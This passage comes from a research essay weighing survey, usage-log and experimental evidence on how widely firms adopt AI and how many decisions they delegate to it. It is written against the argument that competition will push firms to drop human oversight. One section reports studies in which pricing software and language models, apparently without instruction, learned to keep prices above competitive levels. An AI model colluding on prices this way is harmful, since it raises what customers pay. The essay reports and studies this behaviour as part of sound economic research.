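| McKinsey, Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% of respondents |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap comes from which firms the researchers count and how much weight they give each, as John Haltiwanger, an economist who worked on the Census study, explains in the Richmond Fed's podcast interview *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). (He also gives the 58 percent in the table, for a survey of finance executives that is evidently the same one.) The median American firm has fewer than five employees, and the 90 percent of firms with fewer than 20 account for only about a fifth of employment.

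If a town has nine two-person shops that don't use AI and one factory with 82 workers that does, 10 percent of its firms use AI, but 82 percent of its workers work at one that does. A newspaper could accurately report either figure as "AI adoption".

Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18 percent to 32 percent. Counting only very large firms in information, professional services and finance raises it to between 50 and 60 percent, or 60 to 70 percent with employment weights. Haltiwanger told the Richmond Fed that the regional Federal Reserve banks' surveys have a similar mix of firms, and that the Census data give very similar numbers for that mix. He also said that the American figure in *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov and colleagues, is weighted by employment. The paper presents that figure, 78 percent, as a plain share of firms, so quoting it as "78 percent of American firms"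 may overstate adoption.

The wording of the question matters almost as much. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. A furniture maker whose office staff drafted emails with a chatbot could correctly have said no. The financial software company Ramp points out in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the measured rate nearly doubled to 18 percent after the bureau began asking about use in any business function. In the four-country survey, executives instead ticked technologies on a list, so a warehouse with robots and no chatbot counts as a user, as does a café that makes its posters with an image generator. Only 41 percent of the firms used language models to generate text.

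The surveys may also differ in who answers them. For the American and British parts of the four-country survey, the teams recruited executives by telephone to confirm their jobs, and didn't pay them. In a footnote to the first version of their paper, Yotzov and colleagues describe McKinsey's as a paid internet survey in which it's unclear whether respondents are executives, though McKinsey's note on its method doesn't mention payment. Yotzov and colleagues add that Census respondents typically aren't executives and may not know what their firm does with AI.

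McKinsey's figure is about five times the Census Bureau's when the bureau's newer question is used, and less than three times when the answers to that question are weighted by employment. The same footnote gives a difference of almost tenfold because it compares McKinsey's 88 percent for 2025 with a Census figure of about 9 percent from early 2024, when fewer firms used AI and the bureau still asked the narrower question.

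Each of these samples has some bias. People who answer a consultancy's questionnaire about AI are probably keener on AI than people who don't. In the Census survey, only about 10 percent of businesses responded during the period with extra questions on AI. A sample of 117,000 has little random error, but its size doesn't correct the bias if AI users are more willing to respond. For example, if 18 percent of the businesses that responded use AI but only 12 percent of those that didn't respond do, the true rate is below 13 percent.

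### The Census series

The Census Bureau's series is still the best guide to the trend in the United States, because the bureau surveys about 200,000 firms every two weeks. The bureau began asking about AI in October 2023, and by February 2024 about 5 percent of firms said they used it. The figure was 18 percent at the end of 2025, but it came from a different question, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the growth.

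Measured by the new question alone, adoption grew slowly at first. Bonney and colleagues still put the rate at about 18 percent in April 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that it had reached 22 percent by July. Over the winter, firms had told the Census Bureau that they expected to reach 22 percent within six months, so their forecast was about right.

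Large firms are still much more likely to use AI than small ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the Census data up to August 2026, when roughly a fifth of the smallest employers and more than a third of the largest used AI. Use also varies by industry. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), around 14 percent of retailers report using AI, and about 17 percent expect to within six months.

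### How much AI these firms use

Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms that use AI use it in three business functions or fewer. The most common functions are sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent), while production, distribution and sourcing are among the least common.

Writing and editing were the most commonly reported worker uses of generative AI (85 percent), followed by searching for information or technical help (50 percent) and analyzing documents (47 percent). Workers use AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, slightly more than the share of firms that use it in a business function. Haltiwanger interprets this difference to mean that some firms know their staff use AI for tasks such as email but don't require them to.

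Sixty-six percent of users say AI only augments tasks, meaning it helps people with work they still do. Only 2 percent of firms report that AI has reduced their employment, and Haltiwanger told the Richmond Fed that the figure is the same for large firms.

In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Ron Jarmin of the Census Bureau reports that about one in four firms uses AI to replace worker tasks. He must mean one in four of the firms that use AI, since fewer than a quarter of all firms use it. Of the firms that have replaced tasks, 71 percent replaced only a small number. Together, these figures imply that roughly 1.5 percent of American firms have replaced more than a few tasks with AI.

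The number of AI-reliant firms could be somewhat higher than that, because a startup that ran on AI from its first day would have no earlier workers whose tasks it could replace, and a firm can delegate to AI a decision that no employee used to make. Still, these answers suggest that there are not many AI-reliant firms.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a regression showing a "robust positive correlation" between a firm's commercial performance and the breadth of its AI use, which covers the number of functions and tasks as well as operational investment. This result comes closest to supporting the competitive argument, because it could mean that the market rewards firms that rely on AI.

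A link between wider AI use and better reported business conditions is weak evidence that markets select for AI-reliant firms. The firms may have succeeded first and then used the money to pay for AI. The survey's questions about business conditions are qualitative, so the answers are impressions, and a cheerful respondent may overrate both the business and its use of AI. How widely a firm uses AI is also a poor measure of how much it delegates to AI, because people may still approve everything the AI produces.

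In the regressions, however, firms that use AI in more functions, or invest more in it, are more likely to report that employment fell. After accounting for these two factors, Bonney and colleagues found no such link for workers' use of AI in their tasks. The small group of heavy users may therefore be employing fewer people while performing well, in which case a study that measures firms by employment would miss their growth.

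### What executives say AI has done

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their own firms over the past three years. More than 90 percent reported no effect on employment, and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, defined as the volume of sales per employee. Counting a small effect as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent, the researchers estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent on average and left employment almost unchanged.

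The 89 percent seems to include firms that don't use AI. If all the firms that reported an effect were AI users, about 16 percent of users noticed a change in productivity, good or bad.

The abstract of the first version gave a lower figure, with "over 80%" of firms reporting no impact on either employment or productivity. The revised abstract changed this to "nine-in-ten", but the results stayed the same. The body of the first version already gave more than 90 percent for employment and 89 percent for productivity. The researchers don't explain the original phrase, but it may refer to firms that reported no effect of either kind. If about 10 percent of firms saw an effect on employment and 11 percent saw one on productivity, at least 79 percent saw neither.

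In Britain, where the researchers could match answers from the same survey to company accounts, more productive firms were more likely to use AI, as were larger and better-paying ones. It seems much more likely that these differences mostly existed before the firms adopted AI than that AI made the firms more productive, because nine in ten executives say that AI has had no effect on their productivity.

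Executives use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, counting the 28 percent who don't use it at all. Seven percent use it for more than five hours. Executives could delegate decisions to systems they never use themselves, but their habits differ from those of the chief executive in Hendrycks's scenario, whose AI assistant ends up running the company.

### What they expect

The same executives expect AI to have much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that it will raise productivity by 1.4 percent, cut employment by 0.7 percent and increase output by 0.8 percent. American executives forecast the largest productivity gain, about 2.3 percent. But around 60 percent of firms expect no effect on productivity, and 63 percent expect none on employment. American employees who answered the same questions predicted that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5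 percent.

Yotzov and colleagues show that executives in their surveys are good at predicting their own sales and employment a year ahead. That is decent evidence that they know their businesses, but predicting next year's sales is a different skill from predicting how a new technology will affect the business.

In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents at organizations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14 percent said it had. The sample changed, but the findings were the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys. The share expecting a reduction in the coming year has since risen to 39 percent.

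These forecasts are some evidence of competitive pressure, but the average forecast is a gain of only 1.4 percent over three years. A manager who expects so small a gain probably doesn't fear going out of business.

### Small budgets and a gap in the gains

Baslandze and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow", and their spending figures support this. The median small firm (fewer than 500 workers) expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $300,000. Per employee, that comes to $357 at small firms and $258 at large ones, or less than a dollar a day. Most of the money goes to subscriptions, services and training.

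Rivals can buy the same subscriptions, so gaps between firms may not last. The researchers also found that firms that invest in AI gain more than firms that don't, but that spending more on it adds relatively little. Spending on AI is not the same as delegating work to it, but one would expect a stronger link between spending and gains if heavy reliance on AI were already benefiting firms.

The study's most interesting result is a mismatch between two measures of productivity. The researchers asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and worked out the productivity gain from those answers:

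implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1 percent and cut its workforce by 0.4 percent, the implied gain in revenue per worker is 1.4 percent. The average implied gain for 2025 was 0.6 percent. When asked directly, executives reported gains roughly three times as large, about 1.7 percent at small firms and 2.1 percent at large ones.

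The researchers think the gap mostly reflects delay, because firms are still learning to use AI and better quality takes time to increase sales. They note that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same people, so the match shows only that executives expect revenue to catch up with the gains they perceive. A simpler explanation is that executives overestimate what AI has done, and the paper lists optimism among the limits of survey data. Choosing between these explanations will require the 2026 results.

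Either way, the gap is a warning about the competitive argument. Markets can't reward a firm for gains that only its finance director perceives.

### Agents and profits in McKinsey's survey

McKinsey's survey is the only one of the four that tracks AI agents from one year to the next. Using agents is closer to delegation than using a chatbot to draft emails. Among respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent say their organization is scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent. "Scaling" means the organization has moved beyond experiments and pilots, but the term doesn't indicate whether a person approves what the agents do. The next section covers more direct evidence on delegation.

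In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents credit AI with at least some contribution to EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), about the same share as in 2025. Only 6 percent are what McKinsey calls high performers, who attribute at least 5 percent of EBIT to AI and describe its value as significant.

McKinsey sells advice on AI, and two of the survey's lead authors run that business, so the firm has reasons to make AI look both valuable and difficult. The flat profit figure is somewhat more credible because it isn't an obvious one for a seller of AI advice to publish. But it also suits McKinsey's message that companies must redesign their work, with help, before AI raises profits.

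The comparison between high performers and everyone else deserves more suspicion because it rests on 92 respondents, whom McKinsey picked by how much profit they credit to AI. A company that was losing customers to its rivals could still qualify. In most business functions, high performers are more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. They are also more likely to have defined when a person needs to check the output. If we take the comparison at face value, it is some evidence against the idea that oversight holds companies back.

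### Adoption rates and selection

Most of these adoption rates weight all firms equally, regardless of size. If every firm that uses AI doubled its sales at the expense of firms that don't, and no firms closed, the Census Bureau's main figure wouldn't change. It can rise only if existing firms adopt AI, new firms that use AI open, or firms that don't use it close.

A rising adoption rate doesn't show which of these is happening, but its speed can rule out some explanations. In the British part of the four-country survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent between early 2025 and the following winter. For closures alone to produce that rise, more than a third of the firms without AI would have had to close in less than a year. For new firms alone to produce it, the number of AI-using startups would have had to equal a third of Britain's existing businesses. Neither happened,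 so apart from differences in who answered, nearly all of the rise must come from existing firms starting to use AI. The rise doesn't show whether firms using AI were gaining market share, and weighting firms by employment can't settle that if AI is also replacing staff.

The surveys offer only hints about whether firms differ lastingly in how much they delegate to AI. Use varies by firm size and industry, and the gap McKinsey reports between large and small organizations in scaling agents grew from 5 points to 18 in a year. The Census Bureau contacts the same businesses every 12 weeks for a year, so its researchers could check whether heavy users remain so. They would also need to ask which decisions the software makes without approval.

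The surveys are even weaker evidence on whether delegation raises profit. They record what managers believe about their own firms, and managers can't see what would have happened without AI. Suppose Ash and Birch, the two parcel companies, both cut their costs with AI and pass the savings on to customers. Each could truthfully report that AI had done nothing for its profits, even though a company that had refused to adopt it would now be losing business. So when nine in ten executives report "no effect", that is evidence against large private gains, but it doesn't prove that a firm can safely go without AI. Researchers could find out by asking firms that don't use AI whether they have lost customers to rivals that do, but the questions in these surveys are mainly about each firm's own AI.

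The surveys also provide little information about new firms. Baslandze and colleagues say they did not use their survey to examine whether AI will lead to new companies that use it very productively. The Census survey covers only businesses with employees. Haltiwanger told the Richmond Fed that applications to start businesses without employees have risen dramatically, and that he and his colleagues are investigating whether this may be partly because AI now does the work of support staff. If so, the Census sample excludes some of the most AI-reliant businesses in the country.

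A few findings hint that sales are moving from one firm to another. Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains went mainly to firms that use AI to develop products or to reach and serve customers, and had no clear link to cutting labor costs. Customers that a firm reaches with AI may have come from a rival or may not have been buying from anyone. McKinsey's respondents mention "competitive differentiation" among the benefits of AI, but that is their own opinion of how they compare with rivals.

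The clearest case of lost business in McKinsey's survey is in software. Thirty-two percent of respondents say their organization decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Some software companies have presumably lost sales this way, but the customers who built their own software may have no plans to compete with them.

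## Evidence on how many decisions firms leave to AI

Adoption rates reveal little about how many decisions firms leave to AI. AI providers' records of what customers ask for are somewhat more informative, as are executives' answers about which decisions AI makes. Economists have also studied managers who overrule software and firms that let software set their prices.

### Four levels of delegation

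How far a firm has delegated a decision depends mainly on whether a person can stop it before it takes effect. The furniture shop could handle refunds in four ways:

| Level | What happens | Refunds at the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | AI suggests, and a person decides and acts | Software recommends a refund; a clerk decides and pays |
| Approval | AI acts once a person has approved | Software prepares the payment; a clerk approves it |
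| Exceptions | AI acts, and people review unusual cases | Software pays refunds under $200; a clerk handles the rest |
| Alone | AI acts, and nobody reviews its decisions | Software pays every refund |

Delegation begins at the exceptions level, where software first acts without a person approving each decision. The levels apply separately to each kind of decision, so a single firm can be at all four.

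A firm's practice can also differ from its rules. If a clerk approves 400 payments an hour without reading them, the firm formally requires human approval, but the software is in effect deciding alone. One check is how often the clerk changes the software's decisions, although a low rate may just mean that the software is good.

### Records of how businesses use Claude

Anthropic regularly publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use its Claude models. Many businesses use Claude through its API, which lets their own software send requests without anyone typing into a chat window. In the September 2025 edition, 77 percent of business API uses followed what Anthropic calls automation patterns, compared with about 50 percent of uses on the chat site Claude.ai.

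Anthropic (2026) reported in its January edition that the share was still about three-quarters in November 2025, and in its March edition that automation on the API had "decreased sharply" by February. One possible reason is that Claude Code, a programming tool, had come to make up a large part of API traffic, and programmers often go back and forth with it. If so, the drop would reflect a change in who was using the API more than in how any one company used it.

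Because of how Anthropic classifies the records, the 77 percent does not measure the share of business decisions that companies leave to Claude.

For the January edition, Anthropic had Claude sort a random sample of a million chat conversations and a million API records into five patterns. In the *directive* pattern, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a *feedback loop*, the user gives Claude a task and then feedback as needed. Anthropic counts these two as automation. The other three, which it counts as augmentation, are asking for an explanation, working on something together, and asking Claude to check the user's own work. In November, 64 percent of API records were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai.

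Each API record consists of one request and one response, because nothing in the data links a request to earlier ones. A programmer who spends an afternoon correcting Claude's code could therefore generate dozens of records, many of which look like separate tasks Claude did by itself. This probably inflates the automation share. The record also ends when Claude answers, so it can't show whether a person read, changed or discarded the answer.

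A task that a firm hands over completely may still involve few decisions. Anthropic gives the example of translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. It uses a separate measure, *autonomy*, for how much freedom Claude has to decide. API users handed over whole tasks more often than chat users did, but they gave Claude less autonomy on average. Claude also estimated that a person would need less time for the typical API task (1.7 hours) than for the typical chat task (3.1 hours).

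The two parcel companies, Ash and Birch, show how a count of requests can mislead. Birch's software uses Claude to check 1,000 complaints a day for mentions of damage, and a manager uses the totals to decide whether to change the packaging. Ash's software uses one request a day to have Claude set the next day's prices, which it applies automatically. Ash has delegated far more than Birch, even though the records contain 1,000 automated tasks a day for Birch and one for Ash.

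The actual requests look more like Birch's. The most common task on the API in November was correcting software errors, which made up about one record in ten. Office and administrative work, including drafting replies to business emails and sorting emails into categories, made up 13 percent. Between November and February, the shares of two business workflows each at least doubled. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was trading, which Anthropic describes as monitoring markets, proposing investments and informing traders, but that sounds mostly like advice.

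Claude also judged that it had succeeded in only 49 percent of the API records, compared with 67 percent of chats. Part of the gap may come from cutting conversations into single exchanges. Still, acting on these answers unchecked would be a large risk for a business, so a person or other software presumably checks them.

The June edition has better evidence about delegation. Anthropic (2026) rated autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges in chat or Cowork and one instruction in Claude Code. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model.

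People appear to delegate more when a product makes it convenient, which is a reason to expect delegation to spread even without pressure from rivals.

Some of the records suggest the opposite. Users took about one and a half times as many turns in conversations about the work of higher-paid occupations as in those about the work of the lowest-paid. Claude also wrote more in the conversations about higher-paid work, so people weren't becoming less involved as Claude did more. This fits the furniture shop's calculation, in which checking is worth the cost when mistakes are expensive.

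People who had used Claude for at least six months gave it fewer directives than newer users did, although Anthropic had expected the opposite. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 to 4 points after Anthropic accounted for differences in tasks and other factors. This is weak evidence that heavy delegation isn't what makes users successful. Anthropic notes that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the data. The data also cover individual users of the chat site, not firms.

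Records from OpenAI don't show how many decisions firms leave to AI. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied consumer accounts and left out the accounts that businesses buy for their staff. They found that about 40 percent of messages asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a piece of writing, while about half asked for information or advice.

### Supervision inside Anthropic

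Anthropic has also studied its own workforce, which is an extreme case because the company builds the AI and has rearranged its work around it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents were doing six hours of work for every hour an employee worked.

According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If the six agent hours per employee hour include this waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 of them. An agent that keeps stopping for instructions or permission is mostly at the approval level.

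Anthropic has gone further in handing work to AI in some of its research. It rates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does a task from start to finish under supervision. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that this share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. This work is at the exceptions level if supervisors step in only when something looks wrong, and at the approval level if they sign off on each result. People directed or shared in most of the remaining research, even though Anthropic has unusually good access to AI and unusually strong reasons to rely on it.

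Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. This is some of the best available evidence for the step in Hendrycks's scenario where companies cut back on checking. But the pressure to check less comes from the volume of output, and would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors.

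So far, the company's employees have built tools to monitor the agents instead of letting them run unwatched. Business Today reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring. Monitoring tools let employees read selected outputs instead of all of them, which moves the company from approving every output toward reviewing exceptions. But this shift took more human effort, which counts against the expectation that companies will simply drop oversight for the sake of efficiency.

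Output per person rose over the same period. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that those employees produced more code and closed more sales as they took up new AI tools. The researchers can't separate the effect of delegating decisions from that of having better tools, and they work for the company that sells the tools.

Anthropic's interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reported in *Working with AI* (2026), suggest that companies mostly change what people do around the AI. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles. One approach was to move jobs "toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish" (quoted in Cawley, *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs*, TechRadar, 2026). Because the companies all use Claude, the interviews probably leave out those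 that tried handing work to it and gave up.

### What executives report about decision rights

MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked survey respondents directly whether AI has the authority to make decisions. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) is based on 2,102 responses collected from 116 countries in spring 2025 and interviews with 11 executives. BCG sponsored the research and employs three of the five authors. It also sells advice on adopting AI, so it gains if executives conclude that they need to reorganize quickly.

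Although 35 percent of respondents said that their organization had adopted AI agents, only 10 percent agreed that AI systems at their organization had decision-making authority, and 14 percent that they worked independently of people. Many organizations therefore seemed to be using agents at the advice or approval level, as Chevron's chief data officer said her company did: "We always have a human in the loop".

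Thirty-five percent of respondents expected AI to have decision-making authority in three years. Ransbotham and colleagues describe this as 250 percent growth in that authority, but the figure is the growth in the share of people who agree with a statement. NetDragon, which uses software to handle leave requests, could truthfully agree with that statement, and so could a bank that lets software approve every loan.

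Among organizations that used agents extensively, 54 percent were investing in systems where AI "decides and implements", compared with 25 percent of organizations with some adoption. More of the extensive users (79 percent) were investing in AI that produces insights for a human decision-maker, and Ransbotham and colleagues stress this figure. The 54 percent figure matters more for the claim about markets because it suggests that heavy users of AI also delegate more decisions to it. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company can invest in such a system long before trusting it with anything important.

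In one interview, Chandra Kapireddy, formerly of Truist Bank, described involving people in some uses of AI but not others, depending on the risk. He also doubted that any bank used AI in decisions affecting customers without a person involved. He probably meant newer systems based on language models, because fraud-detection software has automatically blocked suspicious card payments for years.

Among extensive users of agents, 73 percent thought that AI changed their organization's ability to stand out from others, compared with 53 percent of those with no plans to adopt agents. These are beliefs, and the people who had invested most had the most reason to hold them. Ransbotham and colleagues expect competitive advantage to come from better organization rather than early access to agents, because software vendors are building agents into products that companies already own.

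### What happens when managers overrule the software

Several studies help to show whether delegation itself pays, by comparing decisions where the software prevails with similar decisions where a person does.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers still decided whom to hire. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer. Managers who often chose a yellow applicant over a green one hired workers who left sooner than those hired by other managers with similar applicants.

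If the managers had known something important that the test missed, their exceptions should have turned out well. The results instead suggest that many managers were biased or mistaken, and that the firms would have gained by letting them make fewer exceptions. However, the main outcome was how long people stayed, which matters to a business with expensive turnover but is not a direct measure of profit.

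Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit in a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool that made stocking decisions. Allowing overrides reduced profitability by almost 6 percent overall. The loss came from older products, for which the tool had plenty of data. For products whose sales were still growing, the merchants' changes increased profitability.

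This experiment is close to the ideal comparison because the company and the software stayed the same while the right to make the final decision varied. It supports Kulveit and colleagues because strict human control of every decision cost the retailer money. But delegating every decision would also have cost it money, compared with letting the merchants decide about newer products. A rival that delegated all decisions except those about newer products would beat companies that delegated nothing or everything.

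Human judgment can add value when people have information that the software lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists X-rays with or without an AI prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The AI predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing them didn't improve diagnoses on average, because the radiologists combined them badly with their own judgment. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better for either the AI or a radiologist to handle each case alone.

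In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) similarly found that, across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern holds for business decisions, human oversight will become less valuable as AI improves, which is what Hendrycks expects. However, most of the experiments used short tasks in which a mistake had few of the consequences that make companies cautious.

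A firm can automate an entire task with language models and still leave the decision to people. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company to randomly assign 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers and 17 percent more hires still in the job after 30 days. Anthropic's classification would presumably count these interviews as automated because the AI conducted them from beginning to end, even though it only supplied information for the hiring decision. The gains are evidence that firms can benefit from automating a task, but not that they benefit from delegating the decision to AI.

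### Software that sets prices

Pricing is the best-studied decision that many firms have delegated to software. The software tracks rivals' prices and changes the firm's own, often too many times a day for a manager to approve each change. The manager may set limits and look into odd results, so this is delegation at the exceptions level, and sometimes beyond it.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied German gas stations, which must report every price change to a public authority. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available there around 2017. The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations whose behavior changed abruptly in several ways at about the same time. These stations began to change prices more often and by different amounts, and to respond faster to rivals.

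Assad and colleagues used brands' decisions to account for prior differences between stations that adopt the software and stations that don't. If a brand's headquarters promotes the software, a station is more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to local conditions. The researchers then compared profit margins, the difference between what a station charges for gasoline and what it pays.

Margins rose by 9 percent on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. The software made no clear difference at stations with a local monopoly. In markets with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28 percent if both did. A station earning 8 cents a liter would then earn a little over 10. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software.

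The programs appear to have gradually learned not to undercut each other, so drivers paid more and both competing stations gained. Monopoly stations did not benefit, though they should have if the software had simply been better than people at judging what drivers would pay.

The competitive argument implies nearly the opposite, that a station gains at its rival's expense by delegating. A lone adopter's margin did not increase, and when margins did rise, they rose at both stations. Someone who looked only at profits could easily mistake this for evidence that the market was driving out firms that kept people in charge. An important limitation is that the German data include prices but not the amount of gasoline sold, so a lone adopter could have taken customers from its neighbor while keeping the same margin.

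Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers in the United States. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week. The faster retailers charged less for identical products and reacted when slower ones changed their prices.

These lower prices may not be a sign of aggressive competition. In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow retailer knows that a fast one will undercut any price cut within hours, so it gains little from cutting prices and keeps them high. The fast retailer then needs to charge only slightly less to win customers. It earns more than the slow retailer, but the slow one also earns more than it would if both set prices at the same speed.

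Faster pricing could therefore move sales to the firm that automates without driving out the firm that doesn't. The slower retailer loses some customers but charges the rest more, so it may be in no danger. The software in this study could also follow simple rules that a manager wrote. In that case, the retailer has automated its price changes but kept control of its strategy.

Language models can produce similar effects, at least in simulations. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices for competing firms, and the models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. The experiment involved no real customers or companies, so it can't show how firms would fare against rivals that kept people in charge.

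### Whether the differences last

Selection also requires some firms to keep delegating more than others. Brown and MacKay's retailers did keep their different pricing speeds throughout about a year and a half of data. Any large retailer could presumably have bought faster software in that time, so access to a technology is evidently not enough to make firms equally reliant on it, perhaps because a company has to rebuild its other systems before it can change prices every hour.

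There is much less evidence on language models. The share of directive conversations on Claude.ai rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent in November. These changes suggest that habits haven't settled, but the figures combine all users, so the share could change as new customers arrive even if existing ones behaved as before. The MIT and BCG survey found large differences between organizations at a single point in time, but those with fewer agents may have started later.

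Anthropic could probably measure this by following the same business customers across editions of its index. It would still need to ask them which of Claude's answers take effect before anyone reads them.

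## Experiments and workplace studies of productivity

Experiments are better than surveys at showing whether AI improves a firm's work. If researchers randomly choose which of the furniture shop's clerks can use a chatbot, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a later difference in their output probably comes from the chatbot. An executive who estimates her firm's gains in a survey has no such comparison group.

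But doing a task faster does not necessarily increase a firm's market share. Suppose a chatbot lets a shop's clerk answer a complaint in five minutes instead of ten. The shop's output rises only if the clerk does something useful with the other five minutes. Its profit rises only if that work is worth more than the chatbot costs. Its market share rises only if it then wins customers that other shops would have served. Most studies examine only the first one or two of these steps.

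### Early studies of single tasks

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 customer support agents while their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced and least skilled improved by 34 percent.

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment in which 453 professionals were assigned writing tasks and a random half of them were given ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and the quality of their work was 18 percent higher.

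*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a similar trial with 758 BCG consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants who used it completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster. On a problem the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

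These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the tools they tested are several generations old. In all three, AI gave advice or wrote drafts, and people decided what to do with them. Weaker performers gained the most. If some firms do better than others because their staff are more skilled, tools like these would narrow the gap between firms and give the market smaller differences to select on.

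*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a later trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to some of 5,940 new customer service agents, chosen at random. The day after the trial ended, it gave the assistant to all its agents, which shows how quickly a tool can spread within one firm.

### METR's trials with software developers

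Experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI in a 2025 trial by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had. This is a good reason to distrust the gains that executives report in surveys, since these developers misjudged even their own work.

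In August 2025, METR (2026) began a new trial with more developers and newer tools, but it now considers the results unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR thinks their absence made AI look less useful than it is.

Suppose that AI halves the working time of five developers and makes no difference to five others. A trial with all ten would show a time saving of 25 percent. If four of the five who benefit don't take part, a trial with the remaining six would show a saving of only about 8 percent.

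TFD (2026) reanalyzes METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimates a 6 percent speedup across the sample, and 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) rejects some people's reading of the new data as showing an 18 percent gain. METR thinks that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

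If good programmers won't work without AI, a software company that bans it may have trouble hiring, even if its customers don't care how it writes its code. This would put labor-market pressure on firms to adopt AI. But the developers who refused wanted AI for their own work, which doesn't mean they wanted it to make decisions without them.

### A company that doubled its programmers' output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the programmers of a whole company, a mid-sized firm that sells customer support software, using records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it makes the change part of the program, usually after a colleague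 has reviewed it.

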